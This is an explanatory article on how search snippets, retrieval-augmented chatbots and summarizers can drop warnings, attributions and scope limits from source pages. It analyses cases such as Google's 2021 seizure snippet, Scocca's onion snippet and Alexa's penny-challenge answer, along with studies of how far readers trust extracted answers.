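# How answer extraction drops warnings and turns cautionary sources into harmful instructions

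## How search engines and chatbots take answers out of pages

Answer extraction means selecting part of a source and presenting it, copied or rewritten, as the answer to a question. Search engines show an extracted paragraph above their ordinary results, and voice assistants read such a paragraph aloud. Chatbots look up documents and write a reply from what they find. The user gets only the part that seemed to answer the question, often with a link to the source.

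Leaving out part of a page usually does little harm. It can do a great deal of harm when the missing part is a "do not", a refutation or a note on whom the advice suits. The answer may then be a reversal, meaning that it recommends or asserts what its source warned against or denied. In 2021, for instance, Google showed a list of things not to do during a seizure as advice on what to do.

Few people who search the web can now avoid extracted answers. Google reports that more than 2 billion people see its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of the results that a language model writes from several pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 84.3% for those beginning with "how". About half the queries concerned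 sports, so the overall rate is a poor guide to everyday searching.

A system can turn a page into an answer by copying a passage from it, fetching fragments of it for a language model to write from, or summarizing the whole page.

### Copying a passage

A featured snippet is a passage copied from one web page and shown above Google's ordinary results. Google introduced the format in January 2014 and, in a 2018 blog post, called it especially useful on phones and for voice queries, where a page of links works badly. When a Google device reads a snippet aloud, it names the source page and puts a link in a phone app, so a listener who never opens the app hears only the passage and the name of its source.

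Google's help page on the feature gives only general criteria for choosing a passage, namely how well it answers the question and how helpful it is. A patent that Google applied for in 2014, *Context scoring adjustments for answer passages* (Gupta, Venkatachary and colleagues, 2018), describes a method in more detail. The patent does not prove that Google uses the method, but it shows which signals Google's engineers thought worth using.

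The system first checks whether a query is a question. It then cuts candidate passages out of relevant pages, each at least a sentence long and up to a maximum length, and scores them. The score can reflect the words a passage shares with the question, the words it shares with likely answers, and the quality of the page. Next the system arranges the page's headings as a tree, from the title down to the subheading just above the passage, and adjusts the score. The score rises if those headings resemble the question, if the passage sits deep in the tree, if it makes up a large share of its section, or if a question appears shortly before it. Lists also score higher for queries such as "How do I change a tire", since the person probably wants a series of steps. The passage with the highest adjusted score becomes the answer.

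The headings raise or lower a passage's score but are then dropped, along with the sentences before and after the passage. Gupta and colleagues include no check for negation, so a heading that contains "never" still resembles the question if its other words match. Bold text elsewhere in the section is added to the path of headings and can raise the score slightly, so a bold "Avoid all of these" might even help the list below it get chosen as the answer.

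The wording of a question also affects the answer. Google admitted in the 2018 post that "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" produced contradictory snippets, because its systems sometimes favored text strongly aligned with the question. Someone who asks how to do something is therefore likely to get text that looks like instructions.

### Fetching chunks for a language model

Most chatbots that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches pieces of text relevant to a question and a language model uses them to write the answer. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into two processes.

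Indexing comes first, before anyone asks a question. Software splits each document into chunks, often a paragraph or a fixed number of words. A model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A database stores the chunks and their embeddings.

The second process starts with a question, which the system also converts into an embedding. A component called the retriever finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it, and a slower component, the re-ranker, puts the most promising ones first. Another step cuts the list to fit the amount of text the language model can accept, and the model writes its answer from the remaining chunks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a chunk is usually no more than a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). In Anthropic's own tests, the retriever passed on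 150 chunks and the re-ranker kept 20. Many systems also search for exact words, since embeddings can miss them.

Each step loses information. Splitting separates a passage from the text around it. Anthropic's example is a chunk that reports revenue growth of 3% over the previous quarter without naming the company or the quarter. That omission is harmless, but a "do not" can be lost in the same way. Retrieval then leaves out the chunks that resemble the question less, which can include the one right next to a selected chunk. A warning one paragraph above the answer is therefore retrieved only if it also resembles the question closely enough. Re-ranking and trimming remove more, and the model leaves out part of what it receives.

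Engineers still have reasons to split documents, even though current models can read very long texts. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that a single embedding for a long document blurs its details into its dominant themes, and that models do less well with full-length documents than with the relevant parts. Small collections may not need splitting, and Anthropic advises developers with less than about 500 pages of material to put all of it into the prompt. Splitting larger collections involves a trade-off. In medical texts, according to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), smaller chunks are easier to retrieve but may lack sufficient context.

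In May 2026, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners that lists RAG and "query fan-out" among the techniques behind AI Overviews. In fan-out, the model sends out several related queries, so a question about a weedy lawn also leads to a search for the best herbicides. Google says owners need not break their pages into small pieces because its systems can find the relevant piece, but the guide does not explain how those systems decide where a piece begins and ends.

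### Summarizing a whole document

A person may also give a program an entire article and ask for a summary. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source or, in some systems, clause-sized pieces of text called discourse units. An abstractive summary puts the content into new words.

Extraction discards the unselected sentences and the links between the selected ones. A "but" or a "that's why" may remain after the sentence it refers to has been removed. An abstractive summary can repair these links, but its rewording may drop a condition or a hedge. In that case the program received the warning and left it out, whereas a model in a RAG system may never have received it. The two failures can look identical from the outside, which is one reason the cause of a published incident is often uncertain.

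### What framing is, and three ways of losing it

Framing is anything in a source that helps the reader interpret a passage, such as a heading, a "do not", an attribution, or a stated limit. Answer extraction can lose it in at least three ways.

Extraction can turn a warning into an instruction by dropping a negation. Every negative word has a scope, the stretch of text it applies to. In "do not soak the pan," the scope is a single clause, but a heading such as "Things to avoid" can cover a dozen list items that have no negative words of their own. Any of those items will read as an instruction if it is extracted without the heading.

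Extraction can also drop an attribution. Writers often quote a claim in order to reject it, and without the attribution the claim looks like the writer's own view. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) gives a small example of the same confusion. From the sentence "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing", a language model derived the statement that the girl steals and labeled it factual. Human judges marked it wrong. The example comes from an analysis of recurring errors, so it doesn't show how often models make this one.

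Finally, extraction can drop the limit on who advice is for, so that advice for some people reaches everyone. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes how Glassman searched Google for the daily dose of folate in pregnancy and got two extracted answers, one ten times the other. The page behind the larger figure recommended it only for pregnancies at higher risk of neural tube defects. Both answers quoted their pages correctly, and Glassman opened the pages because the doses differed. If Google had shown only the larger dose, nothing on the screen would have indicated that it was meant for higher-risk pregnancies.

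Cautions are scarce in answers of this sort. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguards in 11% of the AI Overviews and 7% of the featured snippets. These figures don't measure how many of the missing cautions were in the source pages.

### An invented example: the cast-iron pan

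Suppose a cooking site has a short page on cast iron. The page has an introduction, then a list of five items under the heading "Never do this to a cast-iron pan", and finally a paragraph on what to do instead. A program splits the page into three chunks, and somebody asks "how do I clean a cast-iron pan".

| Chunk | Text | Main words shared with the question |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cast iron can outlast its owner. Most ruined skillets come from a few bad habits. Never do this to a cast-iron pan | cast-iron, pan |
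| B | 1. Clean the cast-iron pan in the dishwasher. 2. Leave the pan to soak in the sink overnight. 3. Scour off the black coating with steel wool. 4. Let it dry by itself on the rack. 5. Store it with the lid on while it is still damp. | clean, cast-iron, pan |
| C | Hot water, a soft brush and a towel are enough. Finish with a thin film of oil. | none |

A keyword search picks chunk B, the only one that contains all three main words of the question. An embedding search would probably pick it too, because it lists things one does to a pan at the sink. Chunk C has the right advice but shares no main words with the question. If the language model receives only chunk B, it may well reply that one cleans a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher, then soaks it overnight. Every word of that reply is on the page, but it omits the "never" in chunk A, which applied to all five items.

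A strong language model might reject the list because it learned in training that dishwashers ruin cast iron. A system that only copies text lacks this safeguard and is even more likely to choose the list. The method of Gupta and colleagues favors the list because its heading shares "cast-iron pan" with the question, it fills its whole section, and the question opens with "how do I", which favors lists.

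Whether the items keep their warning depends largely on where the cut falls. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026) uses a baseline of 512-character chunks, each of which repeats the last 128 characters of the one before. That overlap would carry the heading into chunk B if the cut came right after the heading. But if the cut came after the third item, items four and five would lose their "never", because the first three items run to more than 128 characters. The comparison also includes a method that splits documents at their headings, which would keep the list and its heading together if the page's author had marked it as a heading.

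### Why entailment is too weak a test

Researchers often check an answer against its source by asking whether the source entails it, meaning that the answer must be true whenever the source is. For example, *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to judge summaries one sentence at a time and to count a sentence as faithful if the source directly supports or trivially entails its factual claims.

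The entailment test is hard to apply to "Clean the cast-iron pan in the dishwasher" because it is a command. Commands are neither true nor false, so strictly speaking a source can't entail one. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) treats non-declarative sentences separately because a checker can't directly evaluate their factual accuracy. One could restate the command as "you should clean the pan in the dishwasher", and a perfect test that had the whole page would then reject it, but even a careful checker could pass it if given only chunk B as the source.

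Real checkers also make mistakes. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) reports that entailment models tend to give high scores to pairs of texts that share many words, which makes them unreliable when the few words that differ include a negation. An answer that copies a source's words but reverses its meaning is therefore close to the worst case for these models.

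An answer can mislead even when its source entails it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a source that reads "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." The summary "He eats an apple" counts as entailed, but a reader who takes "he" to be Jack will believe something false. Glassman and colleagues describe a real case. Glassman asked Google how the chance of fraternal twins changes with the mother's age, and got rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for several age groups over 35. The source page covered only women who had used assisted reproductive technology, and the extract left out its rate for women under 35, which was higher still. If the extract had stated that the figures covered only these women, every figure would have followed from the page, but readers could still have wrongly assumed that the younger women in this group had fewer twins.

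Faithfulness therefore has to ask for more than entailment. An answer is faithful if it leaves its reader with what the source conveys.

Fabrication is a different failure, in which the system produces content that is not in its sources. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists hallucination, the usual term for fabrication, and separately acknowledges that the system may "misinterpret web content or miss context". Google guards against fabrication mainly by tying each answer to retrieved pages, but this alone does not prevent a reversal, because the words of a reversed answer can come straight from such a page.

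Measurements of accuracy can also miss dropped warnings. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims, used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages, and found 11.0% unsupported. The largest group of unsupported claims, 7.0% of all claims, is labeled "omitted", meaning that the cited pages do not address the claim. The study does not count cautions that appear on the cited page but are missing from the overview. It also removes the overview's section headings before checking, so a list under "What to avoid" could reach the checker as bare instructions.

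A link to the source gives readers only limited protection. Someone who doubts the advice about the pan can open the page, search for "dishwasher" and find the exact sentence, but they won't know that the author meant the opposite unless they read the heading above it.

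## The 2021 seizure snippet: a list of things not to do shown as advice

On October 16, 2021, the Twitter user @soft posted a Google answer about what to do after a seizure next to the web page it came from. The featured snippet listed four actions to take, but the page, from the Salt Lake City hospital system University of Utah Health, listed them as things to avoid. PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*, published that December, quotes both texts and gives the query as "had a seizure, now what?" It also reports that the news site The Verge confirmed the result at the time.

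| Snippet | Meaning on the hospital's page | Danger of following the snippet |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold the person down or try to stop their movements." | Let the movements run their course. | Restraint can injure the person or the helper. |
| "Put something in the person's mouth (this could cause tooth or jaw injuries)." | Keep the mouth clear. | The person can break teeth or choke. |
| "Administer CPR or other mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure." | Don't attempt this while the seizure lasts. | It is rarely needed, since breathing usually recovers by itself, and it can cause injury. |
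| "Give the person food or water until they are alert again." | Wait until the person is alert. | Someone who is not fully awake can choke. |

The snippet kept the page's wording except for the missing "do not", and a careful reader could have noticed two oddities. In one item, a recommended action is followed by a mention of the injuries it causes. The item about food makes little sense as a command because "until" originally marked the end of a waiting period. Without the negation, it becomes an instruction to feed the person while swallowing is unsafe. Someone who has just watched a relative collapse is unlikely to read closely enough to notice these problems.

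### How a list can lose its heading

Google does not disclose how it generates snippets, so any account of how the "do not" went missing is partly inference. PhoneArena prints the words in front of every item. The snippet's items, however, all begin with a bare capitalized verb, as list items usually do when they share a heading. The likeliest layout is therefore a single "Do not" with four bullets below it. In HTML, the markup language of web pages, that would look roughly like this:

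```html
<h3>Do not</h3>
<ul>
  <li>Hold the person down or try to stop their movements.</li>
  <li>Put something in the person's mouth.</li>
  ...
</ul>
```

A browser displays the heading right above the bullets, and people read them together. In the markup, though, the heading ends before the list begins, and nothing inside the list refers back to it. A program that copies only the list gets four complete commands, and nothing in their wording suggests that something is missing. HTML has an element that groups a heading with its content, but authors don't have to use it, and a program can still copy the list out of the group. Some authors put the heading in bold instead of using a heading element, so a program that looks for heading elements won't find it.

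If Google used anything like the method that Gupta and colleagues patented, the format of the list would have counted in its favor.

The best evidence on the cause comes from Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search. In *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, an August 2022 article for The Verge, Robertson quotes him as saying that preventing such errors is about "making sure that our underlying algorithms appropriately extract enough of the context". So Google itself located the fault in extraction, but Nayak's remark doesn't show whether the program never connected the heading to the list or connected them and then dropped the heading.

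### The risotto snippet: a negation without words

A less dangerous case shows that a page can negate text without putting a negative word near it. A Twitter user, @BrittanyZerr, noticed that a Google search for "How to make the best risotto" brought up a numbered list from the food magazine Bon Appétit. Nozzle, a company that tracks search rankings, compared the snippet with the article and found that the subtitle described the list as the eight most common mistakes in cooking risotto. Bon Appétit had also crossed out each item, but Google showed the items without the lines, as if they were recipe steps.

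A web page can strike out words with a tag that marks them as struck out, or with a separate style sheet that tells the browser to draw a line through them. Neither method changes the text itself, so a program that keeps only the text will lose the negation.

Programs that process web pages often discard the formatting first. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, made imitation snippets for an experiment by removing all HTML tags from medical web pages and then having a question-answering model find possible answers in the remaining text. Their procedure would turn the risotto article's eight crossed-out mistakes into eight ordinary sentences. The subtitle would remain, but far from most of the items. Google's extractor may work differently, though its risotto snippet looks just like the result of discarding the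 formatting.

Nozzle also attributed the choice of passage to Google's preference for numbered lists. It advised website owners to put tasks into numbered lists and to add bulleted lists wherever they make sense. Following this advice makes pages easier to quote, but it also creates more lists that depend on a heading for their meaning.

### What Google changed

PhoneArena found that by late December 2021 the same question no longer produced the dangerous answer. Neither PhoneArena nor Robertson reports whether Google had removed that one snippet or changed the program behind it. In August 2022, Nayak still described the improvements as work in progress.

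Nayak was presenting two other safeguards at the time. One checks whether several top results agree, and the other detects questions with a false premise, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?" Google said its work on false premises had reduced inappropriate snippets for such questions by 40%. Nayak acknowledged that neither safeguard would have helped with the seizure list.

Google's first-aid answers still left out important context more than a year after the incident. For *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, Birkun and Gautam (2023) ran ten queries between December 28, 2022 and January 9, 2023 about bleeding, chest pain, choking, absent breathing and seizures. They collected the featured snippets and the similar extracts in the "People also ask" box, 98 items in all. Most did not address the question. Of the 27 distinct answers that remained, only three told the reader to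 contact the emergency services, whereas 22 of the source pages gave a number to call. At least 19 answers therefore left out this instruction even though their source page included it. The three that kept it gave the American number, although the search region was the United Kingdom.

Birkun and Gautam also checked the answers against international first-aid guidelines. Eighteen of the 27 included a step that was potentially harmful or unsuitable for an untrained person, such as rolling someone onto their side during a seizure. Extraction doesn't explain all of these, since some source pages also contained bad advice. Birkun and Gautam suggest that the answers probably differ from the pages because Google copies the one passage closest to the question and cannot assemble the relevant instructions from the whole page. That fits Nayak's diagnosis, but they too inferred it from the results.

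### Reporting and removing a snippet

Google chooses snippets automatically, and a website owner cannot nominate a page for one. According to Google, users can report through a Feedback link below the snippet that it breaks a policy, contains wrong information or gives an answer they don't like.

Google removes snippets that break its policies, which cover dangerous and medical content and forbid contradicting expert consensus on medical questions. The seizure list would surely have qualified for removal. The page itself stays in the ordinary results when its snippet is removed. However, Google also stops showing any featured snippets from a site that has had many violations. As written, this rule makes no exception for violations that Google caused by leaving out part of a correct page, so in principle a hospital could lose its snippets over errors it didn't make.

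People can report a problem only after they notice it, and a reversed answer that reads smoothly gives them little reason to check. The seizure and risotto snippets became known because people compared them with the source pages and posted the results. Quartz's *Google will always answer your questions but you shouldn't always let it* recounts how a snippet about caramelizing onions changed after a journalist complained in print. Such corrections don't reach the people who saw the earlier answer.

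### What publishers can do

Google's *Featured snippets and your website* describes the three technical controls that website owners have. Owners can use them to withhold text, but not to tell Google to keep a list and its heading together.

The "nosnippet" rule is the only guaranteed way to keep a whole page out of featured snippets. It also removes the description under the page's ordinary search result, which people use to decide whether to click. A hospital that uses the rule may therefore make worried relatives less likely to open its first-aid page.

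The "data-nosnippet" attribute is more selective, because the owner attaches it to particular pieces of text. It suits cases where a snippet contains too much. In March 2023, for example, Google copied the stray label "Advertisement" from a Mayo Clinic page into a snippet, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Featured Snippets Go Wrong, Consider Using data-nosnippet* (2023) recommended the attribute as a remedy. If a snippet instead omits the heading above a dangerous list, the owner would have to mark the list itself, so that Google can't show it at all. Marking only the heading would guarantee that any snippet of the list appeared without it.

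The third control, "max-snippet", limits the length of extracts. Google shows a featured snippet only if it can display enough text to be useful, so a low limit makes one less likely. The necessary length varies with the language and the device, and Google gives no exact minimum, so owners have to lower the limit by trial and error. If a snippet still appears, it may have even less room for context.

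These controls govern extracts on Google's results page. In June 2026, Britain separately required Google to let publishers stop its AI features from using their content, according to KSL's *Google must let UK publishers opt out of AI search*. Like the controls, this requirement lets publishers withhold material but does not keep a warning attached to it.

Publishers can also write the warning into each list item. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has the heading "What to avoid", then the line "Don't take these actions", and then a list that starts with "Don't hold the person down". If a program dropped the heading and the line below it, this item would still be safe. In the risotto article, the publisher could likewise write "Don't" before each mistake as well as crossing it out.

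Repeating the negation in every item is probably the best protection for a page that gets copied word for word, and the only drawback is a less elegant list. The negation has to be part of each item's sentence. If the Utah page did have "DO NOT" in front of every item, as PhoneArena's version suggests, the words may have been separate labels that the extractor skipped. Repetition protects less well against a language model that rewrites the list.

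### Whether readers believe snippets and open the page

How much harm a reversed snippet does depends on whether people believe it and whether they open the source page. Two experiments address these questions, though neither used a reversed snippet.

In the 2022 experiment, Bink and colleagues asked 96 people in the United Kingdom four medical questions each, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. Most people in a pilot survey had been unsure of the answers. Participants answered each question, looked at a page of ten search results, rated how credible each result was, and answered again. Depending on the condition, the page had no featured snippet, a correct one, an incorrect one, or one that contradicted the participant's first answer. The researchers used systematic reviews of the medical evidence to decide which answers counted as correct.

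| Featured snippet | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Incorrect | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Contradicting the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% |

A single wrong snippet thus cut the share of correct answers by almost half, even though nine other results appeared below it. Average confidence on a seven-point scale also rose from 3.36 to 4.89 after an incorrect snippet, and it ended at 4.89 after a correct one too. After seeing an incorrect snippet, 80.4% of people who had been unsure at the start gave a wrong answer, compared with 43.8% of those who had been confident.

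The paper's significance tests need caution. For the incorrect snippets, it reports a chi-squared value of 225.73, but this test's value can't exceed the number of people who changed their answers, and there were only 96 participants. The analysis seems to have counted each person's ten credibility ratings as ten separate cases. The published percentages and effect sizes imply that about 37 people changed their answers after an incorrect snippet, 33 of them from right to wrong. A split that lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the small declines in the first and last rows of the table could easily be.

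Participants rated featured snippets as more credible than an ordinary top result, with averages of 7.8 and 6.49 on an 11-point scale. They also rated the incorrect snippets as more credible than the correct ones, but this difference may come from the particular texts, because the experiment used only one correct and one incorrect snippet for each question.

Participants in this experiment could not click on anything, so it can't show how many would have checked the source. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) let participants click the links in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 182 people with neutral or mild views on one of three debated topics: school uniforms, intellectual property, and whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw one results page with a snippet arguing one side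 of the topic, followed by a balanced mix of other results.

On a seven-point scale, attitudes rose by 0.55 on average after a snippet in favor and fell by 0.28 after one against. Of the 99 people whose reasons could be compared before and after, 32 took up the kind of argument that the snippet had used. The researchers set the chance level at one in seven because they sorted arguments into seven kinds, but some kinds come to mind more readily than others, so this is weaker evidence than the shift in attitudes.

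Only 17.6% of the participants clicked on any result, and about half of the clicks went to the featured snippet. The participants were paid volunteers with no personal stake in the answer, so a real searcher with a medical worry might check more often. In an emergency, checking less often seems more likely, and Birkun and Gautam expect people to follow the prominent instructions instinctively.

An older version of Google's help page said snippets were useful both for the extract and for what people find when they click through. But clicking normally scrolls the reader to the extracted passage rather than the top of the page. With the seizure list, a "do not" directly above the bullets would probably be visible. In the risotto article, the reader would see the crossed-out lines but would have to scroll up to find the subtitle explaining that the lines are mistakes.

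## The onion snippet and the Alexa penny challenge: claims quoted in order to reject them

The seizure snippet left out a "do not", but other answers go wrong by leaving out an attribution. In March 2017 the journalist Tom Scocca discovered that Google was crediting him with a cooking tip he had written an entire article to refute.

### Five-minute onions

Scocca wrote the article, Slate's *Layers of Deceit* (2012), after reading a New York Times recipe for savory scones. The recipe gave the onions about five minutes to soften and start turning dark brown, and "about 5 minutes longer" to caramelize. Scocca printed these instructions as a block quotation and called both times a lie in the next paragraph. He then followed the recipe exactly. After the recipe's ten minutes, the onions were translucent with a tinge of gold. They took 28 minutes in total and needed close watching. He advised cooks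 to allow 45 or 50 minutes over a moderate flame.

Almost five years later, Scocca typed "how long does it take to caramelize onions" into Google. The featured snippet answered "about 5 minutes", which Google had taken from his block quotation, as he recounts in Gizmodo's *Google's Algorithm Is Lying to You About Onions*. Quartz describes the snippet as containing both of the recipe's steps, so Google seems to have extracted text twice. It first took the quotation out of the article, which made a claim Scocca rejected look like his answer. It then took one phrase out of the quotation, which halved even the recipe's total time. A cook who stopped at five minutes would have given the onions less than a fifth of the time they needed in Scocca's test.

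After Scocca complained in print, Google switched to a more relevant passage from the same article. A week later, he said in Marketplace's *False information on the internet is hiding the truth about onions* (2017) that he assumed somebody had made the change by hand, but he had no confirmation. In January 2025 the host of The Sporkful, a food podcast, repeated the search while interviewing Scocca and got "at least 45 minutes" from a different website. In that interview, Scocca remembered the old snippet as "10 or 15 minutes". His 2017 article is better evidence, since he wrote it right after seeing the snippet.

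### Using a sentence and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. Someone who writes that onions make people cry uses the word "onions" to talk about vegetables, while someone who writes that "onions" has six letters mentions the word to talk about its spelling. The same distinction applies to whole sentences. People use a sentence when they assert it or give it as a command, and mention it when they talk about it, perhaps to call it false. Melissa Clark used the sentences in her scone recipe to tell cooks what to do, and Scocca mentioned them by quoting them word for word.

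Because the words are identical, only the framing shows whether a writer is endorsing a claim or quoting it to reject it. In Scocca's article, the framing consisted of a lead-in, the indentation of the quotation and the verdict after it. A program that copies only the quoted words loses all of this. Google's snippet also attributed the claim to Slate, which had published the refutation, instead of to its real author.

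A rule against extracting quotations would not solve the problem. Scocca also quoted Julia Child's instructions for onion soup because he agreed with them. A program would have to work out the source stance, meaning whether a source endorses, rejects, warns against or just reports what it mentions. Researchers have built classifiers that try to separate use from mention.

### The penny challenge

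On December 26, 2021, Kristin Livdahl tweeted that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had suggested a dangerous dare to her ten-year-old daughter. According to Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug*, the two had been doing physical challenges from a gym teacher's YouTube videos during bad weather. The girl wanted another, so she said "tell me a challenge to do" to the family's Echo speaker.

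Livdahl posted a screenshot of Alexa's response, and CNN's *Amazon's Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket* (2021) quotes it. Alexa said it had "found" the challenge "on the web", named ourcommunitynow.com as the source, and read out a single sentence, which began "The challenge is simple" and described touching a penny to a live plug. Nobody was hurt, and Livdahl wrote that her daughter was too smart to try it.

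The sentence came from a January 2020 article about a dare spreading on TikTok. The article has apparently disappeared from the site, so its wording is known from news reports. Arab News gives the headline as "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral 'Outlet Challenge' Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!" Arab News and Fatherly (which relied on HuffPost) both print the text that followed the sentence Alexa read, which said the sparks were supposed to bring internet fame and added, in parentheses, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" The article therefore had a warning at the top and another just after the extracted sentence. The site described the article as a warning to parents, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Amazon's Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch a penny to a live socket*.

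Amazon first replied to Livdahl on Twitter with a stock apology and a link for reporting the problem. When people objected, its help account asked for more information but sent the message to the wrong person. Two days after the tweet, Amazon's support staff emailed Livdahl that they were working with the developers. The company told reporters it had fixed the error as soon as it became aware of it, and told CNN it would keep improving its systems to prevent similar responses.

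Gizmodo's *Amazon Alexa Told a 10-Year-Old Girl to Play* points out that Amazon did not explain why Alexa had given this answer. It is also unclear why Alexa used this article. XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa's web search results told a child to play* notes that Alexa reportedly relied on Microsoft's search engine Bing, but Bing ranked other articles and videos first for the same request. After the fix, the request produced a generic error message, so Amazon may have blocked this one request without making Alexa better at recognizing warnings.

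Alexa searches the web when it has no response of its own. When Gizmodo's reporter asked Google Assistant for a challenge, it offered what seemed to be prewritten thought exercises, such as inventing a national holiday. A prewritten answer makes sense for such a vague request because it doesn't depend on extraction.

### A false statement and a dangerous suggestion

Unlike the onion snippet, which was false, the sentence Alexa read accurately described the dare. A checker that tested only whether the article entailed the sentence would have approved it.

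The sentence became dangerous because of the request it answered. In the article, "the challenge" meant a craze among teenagers, and the words after the colon reported what it involved. When a child asked Alexa for a challenge to do, "the challenge" came to mean the one she had requested, and the same words became instructions for doing it. As printed in the news reports, the sentence had no quotation marks that a program could have used to detect that the writer was only reporting the instruction.

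The two errors also call for different safeguards. Comparing several sources, as Google said in 2022 it had begun doing for snippets, can catch a false statement if most sources are right. Scocca found similarly short browning times in the Boston Globe, the Washington Post and a cookbook by Madhur Jaffrey, so most onion recipes may have been wrong, and comparing them might have supported the wrong answer. Other articles about the penny challenge would have confirmed the description of the dare. To stop that answer, a system would have needed to check whether the article recommended the dare, or whether the dare was safe.

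A cook soon sees that the onions are still pale, but Scocca heard from many readers who had trusted the short times in recipes and decided that they were bad cooks. Anyone who tries the penny challenge risks a shock, a burn or a fire. Gizmodo reports that two teenagers in Massachusetts faced arson charges after scorching outlets at their high school.

### Why refutations match questions so well

A refutation has to repeat the claim it rejects, and people who have heard a claim tend to search for it in the same words. Their question therefore closely resembles the repeated claim, but it may not resemble the verdict at all. For example, "That is a lie" shares no keywords with a question about onions.

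Fact-checking websites often quote false claims in order to reject them. In October 2024 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, reported that Alexa had been attributing false claims to it. When a user asked whether the Northern Lights recently seen worldwide were "a natural occurrence", Alexa cited fullfact.org and said they were "not a natural occurrence" and that HAARP, a research facility in Alaska, had generated them.

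Almost all Full Fact articles open with a box stating the claim and another giving the verdict. In this case, the claim box nearly repeated the user's question. Full Fact inferred that Alexa had read out the claim as the answer. Full Fact also labels claims and verdicts with a common web standard called ClaimReview, so programs had a way to tell the two apart.

Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) describes further tests that found the same error with other fact-checkers. For example, Alexa cited the Australian Associated Press for the false claim that the US Food and Drug Administration had said there was no evidence the mpox virus exists. This time Amazon gave a cause, saying that its systems had "pulled out of context" text from sources that included fact-checking sites, which may post false claims to debunk them. That confirms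 the mechanism for the 2024 answers, but it's only indirect evidence about the penny challenge three years earlier.

Alexa did not always make this mistake. It correctly cited Full Fact for the statement that Nurofen, a painkiller, does not contain graphene oxide. Amazon said it had fixed the wrong answers as soon as it learned of them. However, five days after the test, Alexa was still giving one false answer about the wife of the disease expert Anthony Fauci. It attributed the answer to an entertainment site that had noted that the claim was incorrect.

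An older complaint is probably another example. In November 2020, the British politician Andrew Percy objected to Alexa's selective quotations in answers about Jews and Israel. The Jerusalem Post describes a video in which Alexa presented the conspiracy theory of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* as fact and cited palwatch.org. That site belongs to Palestinian Media Watch, a group that collects antisemitic statements to expose them.

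Shared words cannot fully explain the onion snippet, though, because Scocca's article also contained a correct passage that matched the query better.

| Passage in Scocca's article | Scocca's stance | Main words shared with the query |
|---|---|---|
| The Times recipe: "soft and caramelized, about 5 minutes longer" | Rejects it | onions, caramelize |
| The sum of Julia Child's times, 35 to 40 minutes: "That is how long it takes to caramelize onions." | Endorses it | how long, take, caramelize, onions |
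| "Give yourself 45 or 50 minutes to brown onions" | His own advice | onions |

Scocca told Marketplace that Google picked the false time because it was near the top of the article. The passage-scoring method that Google's engineers patented suggests another explanation. It raises a passage's score if a question appears shortly before it. Just before the quoted recipe is the article's subtitle, a question that accuses recipe writers of lying about "how long it takes to caramelize onions" and contains most of the query. The method would have counted the matching words in the recipe's favor, and it has no step for counting "lie" against it. The passage based on Child's recipe may also have scored lower because its total and the words that match the query are in separate sentences. Google has not said which of these factors mattered, if any did.

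Every public correction that repeats a false claim adds another copy of it to the web. Scocca's complaint in Gizmodo repeats "about 5 minutes" several times. As with lists of things to avoid, writers can reduce the risk of misleading extracts by putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim. Scocca's article includes the sentence "Onions do not caramelize in five or 10 minutes", which remains true when a program quotes it alone. When Our Community Now repeated its warning after the Alexa incident, it also put "Do not" in the sentence that described the dare.

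Chatbots have had mixed success with refutations. In a later test, Full Fact asked several chatbots again about false claims that its articles had since debunked. Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used an article to answer correctly that some images of Earth were AI-generated, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. Those two may have misread the article or never retrieved it.

### What a voice answer leaves out

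A featured snippet on a screen normally comes with the title of its page and a list of other results. Someone who saw the onion snippet could have wondered why a cooking tip came from an article called "Layers of Deceit". A screen could have shown the headline "Watch Out, Parents" next to the penny challenge, along with the articles and videos that Bing ranked higher. But Livdahl's daughter heard only one sentence and a website name that gave no hint of danger.

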